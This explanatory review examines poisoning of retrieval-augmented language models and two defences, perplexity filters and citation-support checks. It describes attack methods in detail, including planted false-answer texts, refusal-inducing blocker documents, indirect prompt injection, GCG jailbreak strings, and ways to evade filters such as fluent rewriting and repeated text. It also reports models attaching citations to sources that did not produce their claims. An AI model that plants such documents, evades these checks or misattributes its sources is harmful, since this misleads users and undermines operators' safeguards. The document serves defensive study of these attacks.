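# Perplexity filtering and citation-support checking as defences for retrieval-augmented language models

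## What can go wrong between a retrieved document and a cited answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents on the subject of a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. AI answers in web search work this way, as do many chatbots that companies run over their own files. RAG gives the model access to facts newer than its training data and lets the system cite sources that readers can check. It also gives anyone who can add a document to the collection being searched some influence over the answer.

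Two of the simpler defences against planted documents use only text. A perplexity filter removes documents whose wording has low probability under a language model. A citation-support check tests whether a cited source contains evidence for the statement that cites it.

### One question, from search to citation

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. They had first split their collection of Wikipedia text into about 40,800 passages of roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

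The search component scores the passages against the question and returns the k best, the "top-k". Khan and Bhuyan took the top five by BM25, an older formula that gives higher scores to passages that share words with the question. Other systems use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of a passage T for a question Q is then Sim(f(Q), g(T)), where f and g are the encoders for questions and passages and Sim is usually a dot product or a cosine. Neither kind of score measures whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

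The system then numbers the five passages and puts them in a prompt with the question and the operator's instructions. Khan and Bhuyan instructed the model to answer only from the passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited passage 1, from the article on Ledger. Passage 4, which it did not use, was a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series.

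### What the citation marker is worth

The citation marker at the end of a generated sentence is itself generated text, like the words before it. Commercial systems add data about the source. Anthropic's *Citations*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes a model that outputs citations in a standard format, which software then parses into quoted text and a position in the document. OpenAI returns inline citations for its web search along with each source's address, title and location. Google supplies data linking a span of Gemini's answer to web sources, from which an application can build its own citations. An application can use this data to link a sentence to a source, but the data is not evidence that the model took the sentence from that source.

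Some systems write the answer first and add citations afterwards. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found that 58% of methods based on external evidence retrieve it before the model writes, while 18% look for it afterwards. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that adding citations later raises the risk of a mismatch between answer and source. However, when Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, human annotators found every claim properly backed in 78% of answers with citations added or checked in a second pass, against 69% of answers written with their citations in one pass. Annotators also found citations that were invented or came from outside the collection in 37% of the two-pass answers and 41% of the one-pass answers, so citations from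 either approach need checking.

A cited document may support a claim without being its source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement, and as faithful only if the document also causally affected the statement. A model that learned during training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can generate that sentence without using the retrieved documents, then cite whichever passage agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they consider any citation added in a separate later step unfaithful by design.

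Khan and Bhuyan measured how easily a citation moves to another passage. They appended four words of the model's own answer to passage 4, the television plot summary, and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead of the Ledger article, which was still in the prompt. The citation moved for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%) on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and for between 2.9% and 14.8% of claims across four datasets. The two prompts differed only in the four added words, so those words caused the whole effect. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

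Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported a much higher figure, up to 57%, for Command R+, a far larger model. The two figures are not comparable, and the 14% is the safer one to use. The 57% covers only cases in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan object to that condition because the four words recur in 60–74% of answers even when nobody has planted anything.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) give some evidence on why this happens. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped internal activations between the runs to see which of them switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer, at the point where it wrote the answer, was not among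 the most decisive factors. They conclude that a process running in parallel to the writing of the answer can produce the citation. Their experiment used short single-fact questions, and both their experiment and Khan and Bhuyan's used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it remains unclear how far the largest current models behave the same way.

### The attacker and four aims

This literature assumes an attacker with limited access to the system. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) assumes someone who can add a document and keep editing it, send questions to the system and see the replies. This attacker cannot alter or delete anyone else's documents and does not know which language model or embedding model the system uses. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumes a more restricted attacker, who can neither read the collection nor query the model.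 Neither attacker can tamper with the model or the operator's prompt.

How easily an attacker can plant a document depends on the collection. For a company's private files, the attacker may have to be an insider, or a customer whose feedback ends up in the index. On the open web it takes very little. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, put 280 political questions about Japan and the United States to GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini Flash 2.0 with web search on. About 30% of the citations in the answers went to sites where anyone can register and publish, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs. The political parties' own websites made up 60–65% of citations in the Japanese answers and 25–45% in the American ones. The answers tended to follow the easily published pages less closely than other sources, which is mildly reassuring,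 but the study did not test any attack.

An attacker with a document in the collection may want one of four things.

An attacker's obvious aim is to make the model give a wrong answer. The poisoned document states a falsehood as fact, and the model repeats it. *PoisonedRAG* is the standard demonstration of this attack.

An attacker can also benefit from making a system refuse to answer. A restaurant owner, for example, might prefer that an assistant say nothing about his restaurant's reviews. Shafran and colleagues showed that a single "blocker" document can make a system decline a particular question, supposedly because it lacks information or because answering would be unsafe, even though the other retrieved passages are clean and contain the answer. Users may not suspect an attack, since refusals are common and contain no fact to look up. Models that scored better on existing safety metrics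 tended to be more vulnerable.

Unlike a false fact, an injected instruction is text in the document that the model treats as a command. This technique is called indirect prompt injection. Some researchers use that term for every kind of poisoned document, but here it covers only text addressed to the model.

The last aim is a false citation. The answer may be right or wrong, but it cites a source the attacker has chosen. That may be the attacker's own page, which gains readers and standing, or a trusted publication whose name makes a falsehood believable (citation laundering). Khan and Bhuyan were measuring a weakness, not staging an attack, but they found that a four-word change to an irrelevant passage was sometimes enough to produce a false citation.

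### Five texts among millions

A few planted documents can change a model's answers even when the collection is large. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each targeted question in three question sets, each with its own collection: Natural Questions (about 2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, and without any access to the search component, they got the answer they wanted on 97%, 99% and 91% of targeted questions, respectively. When they moved the same questions to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the success rate stayed between 94% and 100%.

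The size of the collection hardly matters because the model receives only five passages. A planted text must meet two conditions to succeed. It must rank in the top five search results, and the model must give the false answer when working from it. Texts that only resembled the question were retrieved almost every time but produced the attacker's answer on just 3% of Natural Questions items. Texts that met both conditions filled nearly all five places, leaving the model almost no genuine evidence. Documents containing an instruction instead of a false fact were also effective, with success rates of 62%, 93% and 71% on the three sets.

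These figures come from 100 questions per set, all with short factual answers, and the systems answered only 70–83% of them correctly with no attack. The attack's success rate fell when the search returned more than five passages, because clean texts took the extra places. It fell to 70–87% against two RAG designs that assess what they retrieve, and to 52–72% against an agent that searches in several steps. The models belong to the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 2, long since replaced, so the exact percentages should not be read as estimates for current systems, though the argument about five places does not depend on the models' age.

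### Where the two defences sit

A perplexity filter runs before the model generates an answer. The operator can apply it when a document enters the collection, or later, to the few passages that the search returns. It checks only the document's wording. In principle it can stop an attack with any of the four aims, since each needs a poisoned document to get through, but only if the language model that does the scoring assigns that document's text an unusually low probability.

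The support check runs after the answer is written and compares a claim in it with the source cited for that claim. It often uses an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another. The check works best against false citations. It doesn't help with refusals, because they make no claim about the subject. It also fails if the system repeats a falsehood and cites the poisoned document it came from, since that document does support the claim.

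### How to count success

Studies of both defences report the same few measures, which are easy to confuse. Suppose someone tests a perplexity filter on 950 clean passages and 50 poisoned ones, with five poisoned passages for each of ten targeted questions. These counts are invented.

| What the tester counts | Count | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages that the filter flags | 40 of 50 | Recall | 80% |
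| Clean passages that the filter flags | 95 of 950 | False-positive rate | 10% |
| Pairs of one poisoned and one clean passage in which the poisoned one gets the more suspicious score | 42,750 of 47,500 | AUC | 0.90 |
| Targeted questions that get the attacker's answer, filter off | 9 of 10 | Attack success rate | 90% |
| Targeted questions that get the attacker's answer, filter on | 4 of 10 | Attack success rate | 40% |

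Recall is the share of attacked items that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. (Zou and colleagues also report a "recall", but theirs is the share of planted texts that the search returns.) Because planted texts are rare, a filter with a 10% false-positive rate can discard far more clean texts than planted ones. Over the whole Natural Questions collection, this filter would discard about 268,000 clean texts to catch four out of five planted ones. If the operator ran it only on the five passages retrieved for each question, and the errors were independent, about 41% of questions with no planted texts would lose at least one clean passage.

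Recall and the false-positive rate depend on where the operator sets the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. It is useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with a good AUC can still have poor recall at the false-positive rates an operator could accept.

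Attack success rate counts questions, while recall counts documents, so the two need not change together. In the table, the filter removes 80% of the poisoned passages, but the attack still succeeds on four out of ten questions because the ten remaining passages are enough. Zou and colleagues observed this effect in experiments when they varied the number of planted texts among the five retrieved. The success rate rose with each added text and was very high once four of the five were planted.

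## How does a perplexity filter work?

A language model processes a text one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Perplexity turns the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow into one number. For a text X of t tokens,

PPL(X) = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(x_i | x_<i))

where p(x_i | x_<i) is the probability of token x_i given all the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, flips the sign, and undoes the logarithm with the exponential.

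Suppose the four tokens of a short text have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.83. The model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had 2.83 equally likely tokens to choose from. Replacing the last token with one that has a probability of 0.001 lowers the average to −2.42 and raises the perplexity to about 11.2. The same substitution in a text of 100 tokens would raise the perplexity by less than 6%.

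A perplexity filter compares this number with a limit the operator sets in advance. Some papers leave out the final exponential and call the average itself "perplexity", so they would report 1.04 instead of 2.83.

### Gibberish at the end of a prompt

The filter came into use for language models through two papers from August and September 2023, neither about retrieval. Both responded to GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack from earlier that year. GCG automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes a chatbot comply with a forbidden request when added after it. The search optimises only for this effect, so the string usually looks like gibberish.

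In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the relevant ones were above 200. But some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, so a threshold alone did not separate the two groups well. They measured performance with F2, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are attacks) and gives recall more weight. The best single threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2%. A classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length scored 94.2%. Length helped because a GCG string is added to a complete request, while many ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity were very short.

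That classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but none of the 23 that people had written by hand, because those read like normal text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried the filter with five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter passed all of them. It stopped nearly every GCG prompt, but on a separate set of everyday instructions it wrongly flagged 6.3% of prompts on average, and 8.9% in a version that scored short stretches of text separately.

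Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and searched for strings with low perplexity. These strings almost always got past the whole-text filter, but only 20% got past the version that scored short stretches, and lowering the perplexity further made the attack fail. Shortening the string to ten tokens helped the attacker, who succeeded 52% of the time on average and passed the stricter filter 32% of the time. They considered these results encouraging for the defence, but limited that conclusion to the search methods available in 2023. The results also apply only to attacks that need strange strings.

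### From prompts to retrieved documents

Perplexity filtering is harder to apply to a document collection than to a chatbot's input. A chatbot receives mostly conversational requests, whereas a collection can hold encyclopaedia articles, forum posts, price lists, source code and meeting minutes by thousands of authors, so it has no single normal level of perplexity. Documents are also longer than most prompts, so a few odd words affect the average less. And because RAG systems cut documents into passages, a passage may begin in the middle of an argument, without the earlier text that would have made its wording predictable.

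Intrusion detection offers one possible remedy for the missing context. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) scores each entry in a computer's activity log after giving the model context from past entries, and flags the entry if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. A RAG operator could similarly give the model the text that precedes a passage in its document before scoring the passage. This would probably lower the perplexity of legitimate passages, but an attacker who wrote the whole document would also control the context.

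The operator can also score the collection before anyone asks a question and learn the normal range of its scores. The operator also knows which part of the final prompt came from outside. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that scores only the retrieved email, leaving out the user's request and the operator's instructions.

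### Which model does the scoring

The scoring model can be different from the model that writes the answer. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, used GPT-2 to score texts in a RAG collection, and Shafran and colleagues used Llama-2-7b. Zou and colleagues name cl100k_base, but this is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and does not assign probabilities, so it is unclear which model produced their scores.

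Perplexity values from different models are not comparable, which is one of the objections that *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) raises against using them as a common standard. Models differ in their training data and in how they split text into tokens. For example, if each number in a column of random three-digit numbers is one token, no model can do better on average than a probability of 1 in 1,000, which gives a perplexity of 1,000, but if each digit is a separate token, the best possible perplexity is 10. An operator therefore can't take the threshold of 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas found for GPT-2 and use it with another model.

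The choice of scoring model also affects accuracy. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, compared GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, a larger model with more varied training data. GPT-2 did worse on deliberately altered texts and especially on languages other than English, and its false-positive rate was about 6 percentage points higher. Detecting machine-written text is a different task from detecting planted documents, but a scoring model trained on little German will give unreliable probabilities for German in both.

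### Whole text or windows

A passage might have 100 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by 10 odd tokens with a perplexity of 1,100. Perplexity depends on the average of the logarithms, which is (100 × 2.30 + 10 × 7.00) / 110 = 2.73, so the whole passage has a perplexity of exp(2.73), or about 15. The clean Natural Questions passages that Shafran and colleagues scored with Llama-2-7b averaged 15.93. A filter that scored the whole text would therefore rate this passage as slightly more normal than a typical clean one.

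A windowed filter scores short stretches separately and uses the highest result. With a window of 10 tokens, the odd stretch in the example scores 1,100 and is easy to see. Jain and colleagues cut the text into consecutive chunks, but if the odd tokens straddle a boundary, with five in each chunk, both chunks score only about 105. A sliding window avoids this by moving along one token at a time. It needs hardly any extra computation, because the model calculates each token's probability once and the rest is averaging.

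The best window length depends on the length of the unusual text. A long window dilutes that text's effect on the score, while in a very short window a single rare name is enough to raise it. Jain and colleagues got the best average results with 10 tokens, and Google with 20 on its test emails. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that classifies each token separately, using both its probability and its context.

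Windows also create more opportunities for false alarms. If one clean window in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and windows are independent, a document of 10 windows has about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, while a document of 100 has about a 9.5% chance. The operator should therefore set the threshold using the highest window score of each trusted text, and ideally compare documents with others of similar length.

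### Where to set the threshold

Jain and colleagues' rule sets the limit at the highest perplexity in a reference set. This is risky for a document collection because one bizarre but legitimate document could set the limit for all the others. *Someone Hid It* (2026) tested altered documents in collections of about 50,000 documents and found that the one with the highest perplexity was always unaltered.

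A percentile is less sensitive to such outliers. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, score a random sample from the collection and flag any retrieved passage whose score falls in the most extreme part of the sample's range. With 1,000 sampled texts and a limit of 2.5%, the operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and flags any passage that scores above the 975th. The sample may include planted texts, but a handful among millions will hardly move the threshold. Other researchers set the threshold by the rate of false alarms they are willing to accept. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tested whether tampering with model answers was detectable, allowed at most 5%.

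Even a 2.5% limit would discard about 67,000 clean texts from the Natural Questions collection, and the discard rate can be much higher in one part of a collection than it is overall. If 1% of the documents are source code and all of them score above the threshold, the filter will discard them all and can still stay within the 2.5% limit. Separate thresholds for each language or type of document would prevent this, provided there is enough trusted text of each kind. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) makes a similar adjustment for length by comparing each sentence with others that have the same number of tokens.

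Most filters are one-sided and flag only high perplexity, but unusually low perplexity can also be suspicious. Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts ending in 20 exclamation marks had a perplexity below 18, because after the first few marks the next one is easy to predict. These prompts were left over from the start of the GCG search and did not work as attacks. A two-sided rule flags both extremes. It can catch repetitive filler, but it will also tend to catch licence texts, standard disclaimers and other legitimate boilerplate. If each limit is set to flag 2.5% of clean text, the rule flags 5% in total. Cheng and colleagues use a two-sided rule only for the difference in perplexity between the two halves of a passage, which can be unusual in either direction.

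### Why clean text scores high

Short texts are a common cause of false alarms. The first words of any text are hard to predict because the model has little or no earlier text to use, and in a short text those words make up most of the average. Alon and Kamfonas got no perplexity value for some one-word prompts, such as "yes" and "web". *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* reports that the first sentence of a paragraph also tends to score higher than the ones after it. This is a problem for systems that cut documents into small pieces.

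*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities for three short sentences. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60, already far above that of a typical encyclopaedia passage. "This film is bad" has 237.38, and "This film is goodd" has 1,044.97. The typo raises the perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does. A perplexity filter can therefore easily pass a false statement in fluent English, and may reject a correct one with a spelling mistake.

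Alon and Kamfonas also found high scores for programming code, mathematical expressions, misspelled English, irregular symbols and words from other languages. Google's report adds web addresses. Tables and lists of names are also hard to predict. A price or a surname usually can't be guessed from the words before it, and a table lacks the predictable connecting words that lower the average in ordinary prose. These are often the passages that a company's staff most want to look up.

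### Removing, flagging and the cost of running the filter

Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to discard one in ten honest prompts. They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences, such as paraphrasing, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

Removal is easier to justify in RAG because the next search result can often replace a rejected passage, whereas rejecting a user's prompt leaves the user without an answer. Cheng and colleagues retrieve more passages than they need, remove the flagged ones and give the model the best of the rest. If nothing is left, they search again more broadly. This works well for a question that many documents can answer. If the only answer is in one table in one manual, removing that table does as much harm as rejecting the question, and flagging it for closer inspection would be better.

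A perplexity filter takes little computation because the scoring model processes the existing text once and doesn't generate anything. Five retrieved passages of 100 tokens each add up to 500 tokens to score per question. An operator can instead score each document just once, when it enters the collection. According to Google's report, the filter might add no computation at all if the answering model does the scoring, since that model calculates token probabilities anyway. In that case, the model must process a suspicious passage before the filter can reject it, so the system has to hold back the answer until the check is complete.

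## Which poisoned documents does a perplexity filter catch?

Whether a perplexity filter catches a poisoned document depends mostly on how the attacker produced the text. The filter catches most text produced by an automatic search that picks tokens for their effect on a model, because the resulting strings are ones no person would write. It misses most text written by a language model, which usually scores within the range of genuine documents. Attackers can also write text to stay within the filter's limit, which seems to hinder them only slightly.

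### Text from a token search

The filter's clearest success is against the "blocker" documents of Shafran and colleagues, which make a system decline to answer a question. Each blocker contains about 50 tokens that an automatic search chose only for their effect on the answer. The researchers used Llama-2-7b to measure the perplexity of about 680 blockers and the 250 clean passages retrieved for the same 50 Natural Questions items. The average was 15.93 for the clean passages and 290.64 for the blockers.

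Shafran and colleagues report an AUC of 0.05 for this test, which is strong separation with the sign reversed (chance is 0.5). If the calculation treats low perplexity as suspicious, it counts a blocker with higher perplexity than a clean passage as a mistake. Treating high perplexity as suspicious, as is usual, gives an AUC of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Their description of the defence as effective is consistent with this reading.

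The strange wording also makes the blockers work. After a language model paraphrased them into mostly natural text, the system declined to answer fewer than 10% of questions in every case, down from as high as 66% with Llama-2-7b. An attacker who uses this kind of search therefore can't just tidy up the wording afterwards.

Other attacks that search for tokens also produce documents with high perplexity. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, re-implemented several published attacks on a collection of 361,000 Natural Questions passages and scored the documents with GPT-2. One of them, a 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues, swaps tokens in the style of HotFlip, an older method that uses a model's gradients to choose replacements. Its documents had an average perplexity about 30 times that of clean text. Another, from *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), optimises a document for the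 search component and the answering model at the same time, and assumes that the attacker has full access to both. Documents from Qian's version averaged 5.5 times the perplexity of clean text.

Even a short string can noticeably raise a document's perplexity. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted documents that combine an injected instruction with a few tokens, typically ten, added only to get the document retrieved. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, 100 of these documents had an average perplexity of 154.1 under GPT-2, against 46.6 for 100 random clean ones. Many of the added tokens are everyday words ("business" is the most common), so a list of rare words wouldn't find them, but perplexity rises because the words are an improbable combination.

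### Fluent text from a language model

PoisonedRAG, the standard attack for planting false answers, relies on text written by GPT-4. When Zou and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against it, the planted texts did not have significantly higher perplexity than the clean ones. Any threshold that caught most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean texts. A version of the attack that optimises part of the wording for retrieval was only slightly easier to detect.

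Qian got a very different result for the same attack. The re-implemented PoisonedRAG documents had an average perplexity of 412.6, and a filter caught 78.6% of them. The difference is hard to explain. Qian may have used the version with optimised wording, but Zou and colleagues found little difference between the versions. Their own test is better evidence for the attack as they published it, despite the doubt about their scoring model.

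*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) supports their finding. It describes an attack that causes a "soft failure", in which the system gives a fluent reply that discusses the question but never commits to an answer. A language model writes the planted document and revises it until the replies become vague enough. Like the blocker attack, this one plants one document per question and aims to leave the user without a useful answer. Both studies also used Llama-2-7b as the scoring model and Natural Questions as one of their test sets. But the blockers had an average perplexity of 290.64, compared with 12.2 for the soft-failure documents, so the filter's success had little to do with the attacker's goal.

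Zhang and colleagues ran the test on three sets, each with 236 to 275 planted documents and 477 to 495 clean passages.

| Set | Clean passages: mean perplexity (standard deviation) | Planted documents: mean perplexity (standard deviation) | AUC | Clean text lost if a high limit catches half the planted documents | Clean text lost if a low limit catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 (101.1) | 12.2 (2.1) | 0.548 | about 45% | about 55% |
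| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 | about 24% | about 76% |
| FiQA | 20.1 (13.9) | 11.4 (1.9) | 0.197 | about 80% | about 20% |

The last two columns are rough estimates derived from the AUC, not results from the paper. The planted documents on Natural Questions and FiQA have very similar scores, so we can treat those scores as a single value. The AUC is then the share of clean passages that score below that value. The HotpotQA estimates assume that the planted documents there have equally similar scores.

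The averages in this table are misleading on their own. On Natural Questions, clean text averages more than twice the perplexity of planted text, yet the AUC is close to chance. A few extreme passages account for much of the clean average, as the standard deviation of 101.1 suggests. A single passage with a perplexity of 2,000 would add four points to the average of all 495. On HotpotQA, the two averages are almost equal, but the planted document has the higher perplexity in 76% of pairs because most clean passages score well below the clean average.

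At an AUC of 0.760, a perplexity limit high enough to spare most clean text would catch few planted documents, and one low enough to catch half of them would also remove roughly a quarter of the clean passages. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that practical thresholds on HotpotQA produce too many false alarms.

### Why not reverse the threshold?

The planted FiQA documents do have lower perplexity than most clean text, so the figure of 0.197 is not the result of a reversed sign, unlike the 0.05 for the blockers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low perplexity to the revision process, which produces documents that are unusually coherent and well matched to the financial domain. A filter that flags high perplexity would miss all the planted documents.

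An operator could flag low perplexity instead, which would turn the AUC of 0.197 into 0.803. Catching half the planted passages would still mean discarding about 20% of the clean ones. The discarded clean passages would tend to be written in plain, conventional and well-edited prose, while messier ones would be kept. Zhang and colleagues say that the reversed filter would penalise the most reliable passages. They did not measure reliability, and a well-written passage can be wrong, but a well-edited explanation is probably more useful to the answering model than a garbled one.

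The operator would also have to choose the filter's direction before knowing what an attack looks like. The low limit that works moderately well on FiQA would discard about three quarters of the clean text on HotpotQA. A two-sided rule doesn't help much either, because the planted documents don't have extreme perplexities. On Natural Questions, their perplexities are near the middle of the clean range.

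A filter normally judges one passage at a time, so the uniformity of the planted documents wouldn't help it detect them. The standard deviation of their perplexity on Natural Questions is only 2.1, but that is measured across 275 documents. With one planted document per question, the retrieved set contains no others like it.

### Attackers who write to the limit

The soft-failure attack evades the filter, though it isn't designed to, because text from a language model is fluent. Qian's own attack, SilentRetrieval, is designed to evade the filter by editing a genuine passage to improve its ranking while keeping its GPT-2 perplexity below a limit. A language model then adds the false claim in a matching style.

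Qian set the perplexity limit at 50, based on clean Natural Questions passages with a mean perplexity of 28.4 and a 95th percentile of 48.6. A defender using the same limit would flag slightly under 5% of these clean passages. The table gives the results for this collection, with one planted document per question. The success rates are for a system without a filter, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat writes the answers and GPT-4 judges whether they endorse the false claim.

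| Text | Mean perplexity (GPT-2) | Flagged at a limit of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | 28.4 | just under 5% | – |
| Zhong and colleagues' token swaps | 847.2 | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, re-implemented | 412.6 | 78.6% | 48.2% |
| Joint-GCG, re-implemented | 156.3 | unclear | 62.8% |
| GASLITE, re-implemented | 38.6 | 12.3% | 44.1% |
| SilentRetrieval | 32.4 | 8.7% | 57.5% |

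The catch rate for Joint-GCG is unclear because Qian's paper is inconsistent. The main text gives it as 94.2%, but the results table lists that figure for Zhong and colleagues' attack and omits Joint-GCG. The table is more plausible, since a catch rate of 94.2% fits an average perplexity of 847.2 better than one of 156.3.

The perplexity filter flags 8.7% of SilentRetrieval documents and almost 5% of clean passages, so a flag is very weak evidence of an attack. If one passage in 1,000 were planted, a flagged passage would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of being planted. GASLITE, which also limits perplexity but is not designed to steer the answer, is flagged only slightly more often than SilentRetrieval.

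The filter caught some SilentRetrieval documents even though the attacker had already rejected every version that scored above 50. Qian explains that the defender's program was a separate implementation, which could differ in how it cleaned up the text, split it into tokens or placed passage boundaries. Such differences can push a document from just below the limit to above it. An attacker could allow for this by using a slightly lower limit.

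Keeping the scoring model secret would not help the defender much. Qian scored 500 documents with both GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, and the two rankings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.84). Of the documents the attacker had accepted using GPT-2, 91.3% also passed a Llama-2-7B threshold. No study here tested a recent scoring model. A stronger model would predict text better, but that would probably lower the perplexity of fluent planted text as well as clean text.

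People did not do much better than the filter. Ten annotators with experience in language research flagged 14.7% of 150 SilentRetrieval documents as suspicious, against 7.3% of 150 clean ones. The difference is not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064), but a larger study might well confirm it. The annotators flagged 83.3% of the documents with token swaps, so people and the filter seem to miss the same kind of document.

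### Repeated text

Another, much cruder way to lower perplexity is to repeat the text. When Chang and colleagues included the text of their FiQA documents twice, the average perplexity fell from 154.1 to 14.4, far below the 46.6 of clean documents. Further repetition lowered it again.

Repeating a text lowers its perplexity because a language model that has just processed the text can predict a second copy almost perfectly. The second copy doubles the number of tokens but adds very little to the total negative log-probability. If it added nothing, the average negative log-probability would halve, and the perplexity, which is the exponential of that average, would fall to the square root of its original value. The square root of 154.1 is 12.4, close to the measured 14.4. Under the same assumption, three copies would lower the perplexity to the cube root, about 5.4.

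Chang and colleagues conclude that perplexity filtering is fundamentally flawed. They tested only filters that score whole documents with a one-sided limit, and their result is a strong argument against those filters but a weaker one against windowed filters. If a poisoned document contains the same text twice, the second copy can't change the token probabilities in the first, so a windowed filter would score the document at least as high as a single copy. Repetition is also easy to find by comparing parts of a document with each other. Where a system splits documents into short passages, the two copies may end up in different passages, and each would then get its own high score.

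The researchers' perplexity experiment also did not measure how often the attack succeeds with the repeated documents. They state that repetition preserves the attack's effectiveness, but the comparison they cite covers only perplexity.

### What evasion costs the attacker

A filter that caught few documents would still be useful if staying under its perplexity limit made attacks much weaker. Qian measured this effect by running SilentRetrieval with three limits.

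| Attacker's perplexity limit | Mean perplexity of planted documents | Planted document in the top ten | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% | 49.2% |

Lowering the perplexity limit from 80 to 50 reduces the attack's success rate by only 1.6 percentage points. Lowering it further to 30 produces a larger drop of 8.3 points, but a defender could hardly use that limit because it would discard about 45% of the clean collection. This estimate treats the clean scores, which are roughly bell-shaped, as a normal distribution with the same mean (28.4) and standard deviation (12.7). The 95th percentile of that distribution is 49.3, close to the measured 48.6. Even at a limit of 30, the attack would still succeed on almost half of the targeted questions.

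Comparing SilentRetrieval with Joint-GCG, the strongest attack that ignores perplexity, gives another estimate of how much success an attack loses by keeping perplexity low. Joint-GCG succeeded on 62.8% of Natural Questions items, 5.3 points more than SilentRetrieval. On MS-MARCO, it led by 3.5 points. Qian did not test Joint-GCG with a limit on perplexity, so other differences between the two methods may explain part of these gaps.

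Even a weak filter would reverse this order. If it removes 8.7% of SilentRetrieval documents, and the removed ones are typical of the rest, the attack's success rate falls from 57.5% to about 52.5%. Joint-GCG's would fall below that if the filter caught more than one in six of its documents. An attacker who expects a filter has good reason to choose the fluent attack, and gives up only a few percentage points of success. In Qian's implementation, SilentRetrieval was also faster, taking about 15 minutes per document compared with 35 for Joint-GCG.

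Qian also tested whether a second defence would make it harder for the attacker to keep a document's perplexity low. The second defence was a reranker, a model that reads the question and each retrieved passage together and sorts the passages again. When the attacker also optimised the document to get past the reranker, its average perplexity rose from 32.4 to 34.8, and to 35.7 when a keyword search was added to the defence. The second defence lowered the attack's success rate, but both averages stayed well below 50, outside the range where a perplexity filter would catch the documents.

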